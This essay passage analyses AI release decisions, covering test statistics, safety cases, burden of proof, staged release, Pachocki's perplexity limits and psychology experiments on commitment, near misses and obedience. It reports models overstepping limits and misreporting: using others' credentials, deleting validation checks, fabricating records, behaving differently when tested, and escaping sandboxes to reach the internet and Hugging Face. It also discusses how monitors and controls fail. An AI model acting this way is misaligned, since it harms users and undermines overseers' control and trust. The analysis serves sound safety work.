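The other numbers are also debatable. A company that counts only the share of the harm it would have to pay for, say a tenth of the total, would release at any p below 33 percent. If the tests catch only 30 percent of severe failures, the break-even point doubles to 6.7 percent. A company that has invested little in testing can therefore truthfully argue that more of the same testing would achieve little. It could use the delay to build better tests, though that may take longer than four weeks.

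The company can also wait for less than four weeks. Suppose the first week of tests would catch 40 percent of severe failures and the other three weeks another 20 percent. A one-week delay then has an expected cost of 34 if p is 2 percent and 70 if p is 5 percent, in both cases lower than that of either option in the table.

Faster tests strengthen the case for testing before release. In April 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's preparedness work, said automation had helped it strike "a good balance". If automation halves the length of a review without making it less thorough, the break-even point in the example falls to 1.7 percent, so the company should test in some cases where it would previously have released.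 The example does not show whether OpenAI's shorter reviews were as thorough as its earlier ones.

A delay may also be less wasteful than managers fear, because the computers can be used for other work. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes how OpenAI's computing power went to other uses when the company restricted some of its work. But The Next Web concludes from this that a restriction inside one company may not slow development much.

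### What a clean test result can prove

Testing might seem the obvious way to find out what p is. Suppose a developer runs n independent tests, the model has the same unknown chance q of failing each one, and it passes them all. The probability of such a clean result is (1 − q)ⁿ. Statisticians find the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with it by setting this probability to 5 percent:

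(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small q, ln(1 − q) is almost exactly −q, so q is about 3/n. This is the 95 percent upper bound, because if the true rate were any higher, a clean result would occur less than one time in twenty.

OpenAI's simulation for GPT-6 Astra covered more than 54,000 tasks and produced some flags for serious misbehaviour. If a better model produced none, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 3/54,000, or 1 in 18,000. If customers gave that model 10 million tasks a day, that result would be compatible with up to about 560 failures a day.

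The true number of failures could be far lower, even zero. But a model that failed once in 54,000 tasks, or about 185 times a day, would have a 37 percent chance of passing every test. To rule out more than one failure a day, the developer would need to run 30 million tests without a failure.

Most failures are minor, such as a deleted file that somebody restores. For the severe failure in the release-or-wait example, ordinary testing cannot establish whether p is 2 percent or 5 percent. The model would carry out 280 million tasks over four weeks. A 3.3 percent chance of at least one severe failure in that time corresponds to a rate of about 1 in 8 billion tasks, and the developer would need about 25 billion tests without a severe failure to put the upper bound on the rate that low.

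Even the modest bound of 1 in 18,000 holds only if the tests resemble real use. OpenAI's tasks came from its own staff, and OpenAI warns that its researchers may not work the way people do in other settings. The tests may also be too similar to one another. If a developer made 54,000 tasks by varying 540 originals a hundred times each, and the model handled every variant of an original alike, the effective sample size would be 540 and the bound 1 in 180. Malicious users are a further problem because they look for requests that work instead of picking them at random.

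OpenAI tries to imitate such a search with auditor agents, AI systems that alter tasks and surroundings until the model under test misbehaves. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records to replace lost ones without telling the user. These results show that such failures can happen but not how often they would, because the auditors were trying to provoke them. The 3/n rule therefore cannot turn the results into a rate.

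The bound also holds only if the model behaves the same way in a test as in use. In Hsu and Arnesen's comparison at OpenAI, all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in use, which is direct evidence against this assumption. OpenAI adds that test environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. Replaying real tasks helps, but in OpenAI's simulations a second language model makes up the tools' replies, and an inconsistent reply can reveal that the task is a test.

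The error in Hsu and Arnesen's study was in the safe direction, but another model could do worse in real use than in its tests. A developer who doesn't know the direction of the error can't treat 3/n from a test as an upper limit on the failure rate after release. The limit also depends on graders noticing failures, and it doubles if they catch only half of them.

### Safety cases

Since test counts can't show whether a system is safe enough, some developers have turned to safety cases, a practice from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk.

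A safety case consists of a claim, an argument and evidence. The claim might be that a model will not reach the internet during a particular training run. The argument might be that the model has no route out, and that staff would stop it if it found one. Evidence that there is no route out could come from a team that spent weeks trying to break out, and evidence that staff would stop the model could come from drills in which staff planted fake escapes and timed the response. A reviewer can accept the evidence and still reject the argument, perhaps because the team was less skilled at breaking out than the model. That is harder with a page of test scores, because the argument connecting the scores to safety is not written down.

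Researchers who write about AI safety cases mostly discuss four types of argument:

- Inability: the model could not cause the harm even if it tried.
- Control: the model might be able to cause the harm, but barriers and monitors would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause the harm but would not, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- Deference: another AI system, which people already have good reason to trust, judges the model to be safe.

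An inability argument is the easiest of these to test and the first to stop being true. Once OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical for hacking, it could no longer argue that the model was bad at hacking. Control depends heavily on monitoring, which by most accounts is getting harder. Deference first requires a safety case for the system doing the judging.

OpenAI starts with control arguments, which rely on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring during training. It adds trustworthiness arguments as more people use the model. This makes practical sense because customers cannot use a model in a sealed environment. But trustworthiness arguments are weakened more than control arguments when a model behaves differently in tests than in use.

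A safety case can combine several arguments, and OpenAI describes its own protections as layers that back each other up. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose three safeguards each fail one time in ten. All three will fail together one time in a thousand if their failures are unrelated, but one time in ten if the same tricks defeat them all. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence that the safeguards are independent, as well as evidence that each one works.

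OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on September 29, 2026. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page describes it as initial guidelines covering technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigation. The technical part has three pillars, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express.

In alignment training, which comes first, developers should clean their training data, penalise models that exploit flaws in a task, and track how often models recognise that they are being tested, stopping training if the rate reaches a set level. Automated graders should not see a model's reasoning. For containment, developers should analyse whether it is safe to let partly trained versions of the model attack the sandbox. If it is, they should run the attacks and fix any gaps they find. For monitoring, they should watch for misaligned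 actions as they happen and keep a record of the model's activity that nobody can alter.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the guidelines also recommend that several senior managers, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the safety case, and that each be able to veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run should answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. Developers should also be able to trace how a misaligned model's output was used, for example to train or grade other models, so that they can undo the effects.

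This gives the head of safety a veto that the Preparedness Framework does not provide. But the guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned behaviour. By November it listed safety cases among its new processes and required a safety review before a model moved to its next stage, though it did not claim to have solved the problem of rigour.

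The performance reviews are sensible because a manager whose bonus depends on a sound safety case has a reason to look for its weaknesses. But the manager may also have a reason not to write them down, and the other reviewers' vetoes help only if those reviewers can find the weaknesses themselves.

### Who has to prove what

Two companies could read the same safety case and reach opposite decisions. Suppose it contains 54,000 clean tests, a monitor that caught nine of ten planted violations, and a note from an engineer who thinks the tests are too easy but can't point to a failure. One company launches the model because its rule is to launch unless somebody shows that a model is dangerous, and nobody has. The other requires its staff to show that a model is safe before launch. It holds this one back because the evidence is compatible with hundreds of failures a day and a monitor that misses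 one violation in ten.

The companies differ in their burden of proof, the rule that determines whether doubt stops a launch or lets it go ahead. In the release-or-wait example, this rule takes the place of a good estimate of p. If staff know only that p is between 1 and 9 percent, the first company acts as though it were 1 percent and the second as though it were 9 percent.

Which rule is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In the example, an unnecessary four-week delay counts as a loss of 40 and a severe failure as a loss of 2,000, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the people who want to launch. It would be unreasonable to demand the same proof for a small wording change to a system prompt that staff could reverse within minutes. The burden should be heaviest for steps that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.

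A company also has to decide how much evidence is enough. If no evidence could satisfy the reviewers, the rule amounts to a ban, and people under commercial pressure will probably find a way around it. If the reviewers set the standard only after seeing the results, they can adjust it to fit the launch date. OpenAI's wording, "sufficiently minimize", leaves room for reviewers to do this.

The burden of proof can also change during a meeting without anyone saying so. Engineers on the space shuttle program normally had to show that a launch was safe, but before the fatal Challenger launch in 1986, they found that managers wanted proof that it was unsafe. Staff can rarely prove that a model they only partly understand is safe or that it is unsafe, so the side that has to supply the proof usually loses the argument.

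Under OpenAI's September guidelines, a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, so a manager cannot keep the run going by failing to reply. No release decision is this simple, but a company could apply the same idea to one, for instance by making approval lapse if a required test is missing on launch day.

### Learning by releasing gradually

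The release-or-wait example assumes that a company learns about its model only before release. OpenAI has long argued that it also learns afterwards. *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company's principle of "iterative deployment", which is to release successive systems in order to understand their safety and misuse, give society time to adapt, and let people benefit. The argument assumes that AI progress is continuous. If each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, experience with one helps prepare for the next, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI acknowledges that people who expected a sudden jump saw the release of ChatGPT as harmful.

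A staged release can give a better estimate of a model's failure rate than laboratory tests. Suppose the company in the testing example first admits one percent of its customers, who give the model 100,000 tasks a day. If the model fails once in 18,000 tasks, those customers will encounter about five or six failures on the first day. If ten days pass without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate drops to 3 in a million, or 30 failures a day after full release, compared with 560 after the laboratory tests. The model is also less likely to mistake these tasks for a test, because they are real.

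A staged release depends on someone noticing the failures, and on those failures being small enough to recover from. A model that gives slightly bad advice may harm many people before anyone sees a pattern. A model that helps one customer build a weapon may do so on the first day, and the company would then learn of the danger too late to prevent the harm. The first customers may also be unusually careful or well-meaning, particularly if the company selected them, so some failures may appear only after a wider release. A staged release works best for frequent, visible and reversible failures, but the harms covered by frontier safety frameworks are mostly rare and irreversible.

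Whether such a decision is justified also depends on what the developer does about the problems it finds. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz responded to OpenAI's report on the internal model that it paused in July 2026. He praised the company for taking the model offline and for its candour. He argued that iterative development can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but that if they only patch each symptom, they are "sitting on a time bomb". A patched model can do better on every test that prompted a patch and still have the tendency that caused the failures. A developer who can't explain the model will struggle to tell whether that tendency is gone.

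An older objection is that each successful product, even a harmless one, brings dangerous AI closer and leaves less time to prepare for it. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a 2023 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, presents this as a pessimist's argument that "fun chatbots burn timeline". The post also compares OpenAI to an oil company that promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat, and questions whether there is a single, easily noticed point at which such a threat begins.

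The July break-in at Hugging Face gives some support to both sides. OpenAI learned from the models' contact with the outside world. It concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone, extended its monitoring, and now holds that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. But the models escaped during a test, before anyone had decided to release them, so gradual release could not have limited the harm, part of which fell on another company.

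### When a rival will release anyway

Another argument for going ahead is that waiting achieves little if a competitor is about to release something similar. In the release-or-wait example, if r is the chance that a rival will cause the same harm regardless, the harm that waiting averts falls to p × 0.6 × 2,000 × (1 − r). With r at one half, the break-even value of p rises from 3.3 to 6.7 percent. If p is 5 percent, releasing is the better choice once r exceeds one third.

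This arithmetic is sound, but it applies only to harms for which one dangerous model is enough. A terrorist looking for help with a weapon needs only one model that will provide it, so a second may add little. Harms from accidents add up, because a rival's model breaking into one database does not prevent the company's own model from breaking into another. For accidents, r should therefore be close to zero. A company that cites its competitors to justify releasing a poorly aligned model is mostly misapplying an argument about misuse to accidents.

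The argument also tends to make itself true, since every company is somebody else's rival. Suppose two companies have nearly identical models with a 5 percent chance of enabling a severe misuse, one release without the extra tests is enough to create that full risk, and both companies care about the full harm. Each then faces these expected costs:

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
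| Company waits | 80 | 140 |
| Company releases | 100 | 100 |

The company should wait if its rival waits. If the rival releases, the company should release too, because waiting would add the loss from delay without preventing the harm. Both prefer that both wait, but each will wait only if it trusts the other to do so. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and a credible agreement can solve it. The companies' own clauses on competitors mostly describe how each will respond to the others and do little to create this trust. An agreement would fail if the companies cared about only half the harm, because each would then lose 60 by waiting and 50 by releasing, whatever they had promised each other. Someone outside the companies would then have to make them wait.

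OpenAI used much the same reasoning after it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be careful without falling behind competitors.

### Pachocki's common limits

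On November 22, 2026, Pachocki proposed such an agreement. Developers would commit to limits on how far they train their models, and would not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. The proposal puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build the next model. The limits also apply earlier than most release gates, because a developer can track its progress towards them during training. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki considers this urgent because AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and these might outpace progress in monitoring.

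He wants to base the limits on perplexity, together with other measurements. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. To calculate the log-perplexity, the developer takes the probability the model gave to each token, or fragment of text, that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A perfect predictor would score 0. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means that the model is on average about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

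Pachocki published OpenAI's scores as a first step, although they help competitors see where the company stands. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. He writes that models scoring below 0.8 developed transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) adds that a model scoring about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems, and that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7.

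Perplexity is appealing because it changes before anyone knows what a model can do. A fall in perplexity suggests that new abilities of some kind are likely, while a test of hacking skill detects only hacking. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, called it a natural metric to track and to create limits around. But any limit would be partly a guess, because nobody can foresee which abilities will appear at which score.

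Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses. Developers use different training data and evaluation texts, so their perplexity scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score, and near that floor a small improvement may bring a large gain in ability. Written reasoning also makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.

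The most serious of these problems seems to be that the score does not reflect the effect of reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they were almost three years apart. OpenAI made most of its progress between them through further training and reasoning. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's score, the limit would have allowed nearly all of that progress. A developer held at a limit today could likewise work on reasoning instead, which is presumably why Pachocki also wants other measurements. He has not yet said how much weight they should carry.

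Even comparisons between one company's own models may mislead. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and longer tokens are harder to predict. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, since OpenAI concedes that it used only a small amount of unseen text. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also thinks different companies' scores are not directly comparable, while researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

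Developers could improve the metric over time, but the lack of a defined milestone is harder to excuse. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it. Pachocki's example is a successor to monitors that read a model's chain of thought, but a company could build a successor that works badly and declare the milestone reached. A usable milestone would need a numerical threshold, such as a monitor that misses fewer than 1 percent of serious violations. By the 3/n rule, supporting that claim with 95 percent confidence would require a developer to plant at least 300 independent violations and catch all of them. Even then, the tests might not resemble real use.

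Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. They suggested that the first threshold depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This narrows what the milestone would measure but still sets no level to reach. OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they grow more capable, so a strict milestone might hold developers back for years, and there would be strong pressure to choose a lenient one.

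The post also leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what governments might do, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom. The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to the November 22 proposal. Even if one did, verification would be difficult because OpenAI calculated its scores on internal code that outsiders don't have. A rival deciding whether to wait would have to take the company's word for how close OpenAI was to the limit.

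## Experiments on commitment, near misses and obedience

Calculating whether to release a system or wait depends on the decision-maker weighing the evidence evenly. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested whether people do this by putting them in invented situations and changing one thing at a time. Most participants were students or paid volunteers, and no published experiment appears to have tested people who decide whether to release an AI model. But a controlled experiment can isolate one cause of a bad decision, which is very hard to do from the history of a real launch because many possible causes were present at once.

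### Putting more money into a failing choice

An executive who approved the money for training a model may later have to judge its test results. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, studied a simpler version of this situation with 240 business students. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), who reran the experiment in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, describe the task in detail. Participants played an executive at a company whose income was falling, and chose which of its two product lines would get extra development money. They then saw five more years of results. Half learned that their choice had become profitable while the other line kept losing money, and half learned the reverse. They then divided another $20 million between the two lines however they liked. Other participants made only this second decision, after reading that someone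 else had made the first.

Students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it fail gave that product line about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the earlier choice between $8 million and $10 million. This suggests a bias, because people who read the same bad results spent more if the original choice had been their own. Staw's explanation was that they wanted to justify it. Spending money on a struggling product isn't necessarily foolish in itself, since the product may need the money more.

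The effect has proved hard to reproduce. Białek and his colleagues analysed answers from 365 Polish speakers, about 50 percent more than Staw had, and found that participants gave more to whichever product was doing better. Whose choice it had been made no measurable difference. Staw had asked participants to briefly justify their first choice in writing, but Białek and his colleagues left out this step because they thought it would muddle the comparison. The step may have mattered, because people who have put their reasons in writing have something to defend. It is also the part of the task that most resembles the work of an AI executive, who signs documents explaining why a model may proceed.

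Some other attempts to replicate Staw's finding have failed, while others have partly succeeded. Singer and Singer (1986) repeated the condition in which Staw's effect was strongest, and their participants either cut the money for their failing choice or split the funds about evenly. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists the failed Polish replication and a 2022 study with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose researchers registered their plan before collecting data, reports "partial support" for Staw.

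Even where the effect appears, it may not last. McCain (1986) notes that it disappeared after one more round of funding in a follow-up by Staw and a colleague. In his own experiment with 100 business students, it also appeared early and then faded. So a company should probably expect some people to defend their own failing projects some of the time, which is a weaker claim than the one in most management textbooks.

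It is also unclear whether this commitment would make a company more or less likely to release a model. Staw measured how much more money people put into a failing choice, and a company that holds back a flawed model for three months of repairs is also putting more money into it. Commitment might therefore make executives reluctant to abandon a model without making them quicker to release it. The experiments can't settle this because participants could not choose between releasing a product and fixing it.

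In three experiments, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2012) found no sign that people responsible for a failure avoid reading about it. Participants responsible for a bad decision searched for information in much the same way as other participants. The first experiment repeated, with far more statistical power, a widely cited study that had reported such avoidance. The findings are mildly encouraging for release gates because they suggest that an executive will look at unwelcome results if staff pass them on. They do not show how much weight the executive will give those results.

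### Taking the second decision away from the first decider

If people defend their own choices, it may help to have someone else make the next one. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested this in *An empirical test of Staw and Ross's prescriptions* and found that it helped only under some conditions. One reason may be that people also feel committed to what others have invested. Białek and his colleagues mention an experiment in which people were more likely to go on eating a bland cake because someone else had spent money and effort on it. They doubt that this explains their own results, but a new head of safety who inherits a half-finished model could easily feel the same about the work colleagues have put into it.

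Giving the decision to a group doesn't remove the problem. In *Escalation of Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making*, Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman (1984) ran a similar role-play with 183 people, some deciding alone and some in groups. The groups also favoured their own earlier choices.

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways to reduce commitment to a failing project. Three worked best: making a bad outcome less threatening to the person responsible, setting minimum targets in advance that would trigger a change of course if missed, and judging people by how they made a decision rather than how it turned out. The capability thresholds in frontier safety frameworks are a little like minimum targets, although OpenAI's reviewers can overrule a preset test score.

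The advice about judging the process has weaker support. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records a two-part replication by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) as a failure. Their first experiment followed the original materials as closely as possible and did not reproduce the effect, so they ran a second with stronger accountability for participants. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs rely on a similar kind of accountability when they recommend that managers answer for a safety case in their performance reviews. That may still be a good rule, but this research gives it little support.

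Most of these studies used students, whose careers did not depend on the result. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester ran two experiments with managers who develop new products, to test how an earlier mistake affects the next project. How far managers later escalated their commitment differed depending on whether they had persisted too long with a failure or given up too early on a promising product. If AI executives are similar, a company that has just lost customers by delaying a good model might approach its next release differently from one that has just had an accident, even with identical test results.

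### When a narrow escape looks like a success

Staw's participants knew they had received bad news, but people may not recognize a near miss, in which only luck prevented a failure, as bad news. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers count near misses as successes and so feel safer afterwards.

In the first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a fictional manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. The manager made the same decisions in every version, including skipping an investigation of a possible design flaw because time was short. In one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third the flaw caused a problem but the spacecraft survived because of the way it happened to be facing the sun. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well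 above the one whose mission failed. The NASA staff showed the same pattern, so the result is harder to attribute to students' inexperience.

The second set of experiments tested whether near misses change what people do next. Participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to drive. The forecast gave a 95 percent chance of a severe sandstorm, and a storm had a 40 percent chance of wrecking the wheels. Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants the same failure data, but told only one group that the rover had already driven through storms unharmed. In a 2011 article for *Harvard Business Review*, they and Peter Madsen reported that about three quarters of this group chose to drive, compared with 13 percent of the others.

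The drivers' choice may have been reasonable. Suppose a participant distrusts the 40 percent figure and thinks the true chance of failure is equally likely to be 10 percent or 70 percent, which also averages 40. A rover with a 10 percent failure rate would survive three storms with probability 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, and one with a 70 percent rate with probability 0.3³ ≈ 0.03. After three safe trips, the lower rate is therefore about 27 times as likely as the higher one, and the participant should put the risk of the next storm at about 12 percent. Someone who fully trusts the 40 percent figure should still put the risk at 40 percent.

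Dillon and Tinsley's analysis suggests that people with near-miss information felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability. If so, asking members of a release committee to estimate the probability of failure would not be enough to expose the bias, because they could give the same estimate as before and still be more willing to go ahead.

How people describe a near miss seems to strongly affect how they respond to the next hazard. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) reproduces the summary of later experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next hazard and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The researchers found this pattern with hurricanes, cruises in hurricane season and deep-water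 oil drilling, and among people with varying real experience of the hazard.

AI companies regularly face this choice of wording. When an OpenAI model in training reached the live internet in September 2026, staff could accurately have reported that monitoring caught it within 15 minutes, or that the sandbox had failed and the model happened to do little harm in the meantime. If these experiments carry over, the first report would make an executive more willing to approve the next run. An incident report should therefore state what would have happened if the monitor had missed the escape. This is probably the easiest of the findings here to apply, though nobody seems to have tested it inside an AI company.

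### Refusing an instruction

A developer's staff may see a danger clearly and still carry on because someone with authority wants them to. Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, ran the best-known experiments on this and described them in *Obedience to Authority* (1974). A participant, usually a man from the New Haven area, believed he was helping with research on memory. An experimenter told him to give another volunteer an electric shock for each wrong answer, rising from 15 to 450 volts in 15-volt steps. The volunteer was an actor and received no shocks. He complained more and more loudly, and at 150 volts he demanded to be let out. If the participant hesitated, the experimenter used up to four scripted prompts, in the last of which he told the participant that he had no other choice.

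Milgram ran more than twenty variations. These are the most relevant to a release decision:

| Variation | Participants | Continued to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 | 26 (65 percent) |
| Two peers refuse | 40 | 4 (10 percent) |
| Two experimenters disagree | 20 | 0 |
| A peer presses the switch and the participant only assists | 40 | 37 (92.5 percent) |

In the second variation, two actors posed as fellow teachers. One quit at 150 volts and the other at 210, and most participants then refused as well. In the third, two experimenters of equal standing began to disagree at 150 volts, one telling the participant to stop and the other to continue. Eighteen of the 20 participants stopped at that point, one had already stopped, and one went one step further. With only 20 people, the true share who would continue could be as high as about 14 percent, but that is far below 65 percent.

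The last variation may be the most uncomfortable for a large company. The participant read out the questions while someone else gave the shocks, and nearly everyone stayed to the end. Most work on an AI model is similarly indirect. An engineer who runs one test or writes one filter does not release the model, and may not feel entitled or obliged to object.

Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's experiment for a paper published in 2009. He stopped everyone at 150 volts, because most of Milgram's participants who went past that point had continued to the end. Of the 40 participants in Burger's basic condition, 70 percent were ready to go on, compared with 82.5 percent at the same point in Milgram's version. The gap was small enough to be due to chance. In a second condition, 30 people watched a peer refuse at 90 volts before they took over, and 63 percent were still ready to continue. Miller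 notes in *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)* that the defiant peer did not significantly reduce obedience.

That null result is a reason to doubt that one dissenting colleague is enough, as Milgram's findings might suggest. Burger had one peer refuse where Milgram had two, and at a milder stage, before the victim had demanded to stop. Either difference could explain the result. Similarly, a single early objector at a developer may have less influence than two people who object once the problem is plain to everyone.

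In *Obedience Lite*, Elms (2009), who had worked with Milgram, questions how far Burger's shortened version replicated the original. Burger screened out people whom the procedure might distress and ended the session before the worst of the conflict. Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram’s Experiment Today?* describes a 2015 replication by Dariusz Dolinski and colleagues that produced more obedience than Milgram's, though with weaker shocks.

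More seriously, the writer Gina Perry listened to Milgram's recordings and found that the experimenter often went beyond the script and argued with people who wanted to stop. In 2020 she and several colleagues analysed an unpublished study by one of Milgram's assistants. Participants who believed the shocks were real were more likely to refuse than those who had doubts, so some of the 65 percent who obeyed had probably guessed that nobody was being hurt. This weakens the 65 percent figure more than the comparisons between variations, because people could have doubts in any of them. The improvised arguments weaken both, since the experimenter may have pushed harder in some variations than in others.

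The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher also question whether participants were obeying. They argue that people continued because they believed in the scientific purpose and wanted to help. Only the fourth prompt is plainly an order, and nobody who heard it in Burger's study continued. If Haslam and Reicher are right, staff at an AI company are more likely to go along with a bad release because they share the company's goals and trust its leaders than because an executive orders it. A rule that protects people who disobey orders would then miss much of the problem.

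These experiments studied subordinates, so they do not predict what a chief executive will do. They are more relevant to Anthropic's rule that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must both approve. If the two disagree openly, their staff may find it much easier to stop, as Milgram's participants did. But staff will not learn of a disagreement that the two settle in private before announcing a joint decision.

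### Helping a group to hear bad news

Before a launch, some companies hold a premortem, in which a team imagines that the project has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the technique. In 2010 Klein, Beth Veinott and a colleague tested it on 178 people, who assessed a university's plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than the other methods did, including listing the plan's weaknesses. Lower confidence is useful if the group was overconfident, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone made a better decision.

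Klein has also written that imagining an event as past makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying its causes, citing a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell and colleagues. The experiment counted the reasons people gave but did not check whether they were right. People gave more reasons when they treated the outcome as certain, and imagining a later date added little by itself. A release committee could probably get the same benefit by asking staff to assume that a failure is certain and explain it.

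Another common remedy is to appoint one member to argue against the plan. David Schweiger and colleagues (1986) had 120 MBA students analyse a business case in small groups. Expert judges rated the recommendations from groups with an assigned critic higher than those from groups that sought consensus. The consensus groups were happier with their decisions and with each other, which may be why companies return to consensus.

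Critics seem to be less useful when they don't believe their own criticism. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) gave groups of employees and managers a business decision. Groups whose members really disagreed searched for information more evenly than groups in which one person played devil's advocate, though the devil's advocate helped a little. This suggests that developers deciding on a release should find the engineer who actually thinks the tests were too easy and include that person in the discussion.

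The case for voting privately before a discussion goes back to Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s asked students to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer aloud. Participants agreed with the actors about a third of the time. They conformed much less when they could write their answers down, and about a quarter as often when one other person answered correctly. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard (1955) found that writing down one's own answer before hearing the others greatly reduced conformity. According to Behavioral Scientist, replications from the 1980s found almost no conformity, but when Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader (2023) repeated the experiment with Swiss students, participants again gave wrong answers about a third of the time.

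A release decision is harder than comparing lines, because each member of the group knows something that the others don't. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) studied this situation by asking 135 groups of three to choose a job candidate. Each member had only part of the information, and the group had to combine it to identify the best candidate. Groups chose the best candidate more often when their members initially disagreed, even if none of them had preferred that candidate.

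A company should therefore find out what reviewers think before the discussion starts, but perhaps not announce the result straight away. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) found that people who first learned the others' preferences paid less attention to the facts that came up afterwards and made worse decisions. The safest order seems to be for reviewers to record a private vote, share their evidence, and only then reveal the votes. This would take a review body perhaps half an hour, and it helps only if the deciding authority sees the votes.

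### People who oversee AI

The recent experiment most similar to a release decision studied people who approve an AI system's recommendations. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), at the European Commission's research centre, recruited 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some participants received advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. They followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice, so having a human in charge did not prevent the discrimination.

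Unlike participants in most of the older studies, these were experienced people doing something close to their own jobs. But they judged one applicant at a time, with no colleagues to consult and no way to reject the system as a whole, whereas a release committee has weeks of test results and can refuse to release a system. The finding most likely to apply to release decisions came from interviews after the experiment, in which participants described putting their company's interests ahead of fairness.

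## Accident investigations in spaceflight and aviation

Official accident reports, unlike experiments on decision-making, cover decisions on which lives depended. The investigators of the two space shuttle accidents could demand internal memos and question the people involved, many of them under oath. No published inquiry into the release of an AI model appears to have had comparable access. But accident investigators know the outcome, so the warnings that came true can seem clearer to them than they did to people at the time.

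### A joint that nobody fully understood

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traced the accident to a joint in one of the two booster rockets. Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the cases, the second as a backup for the first.

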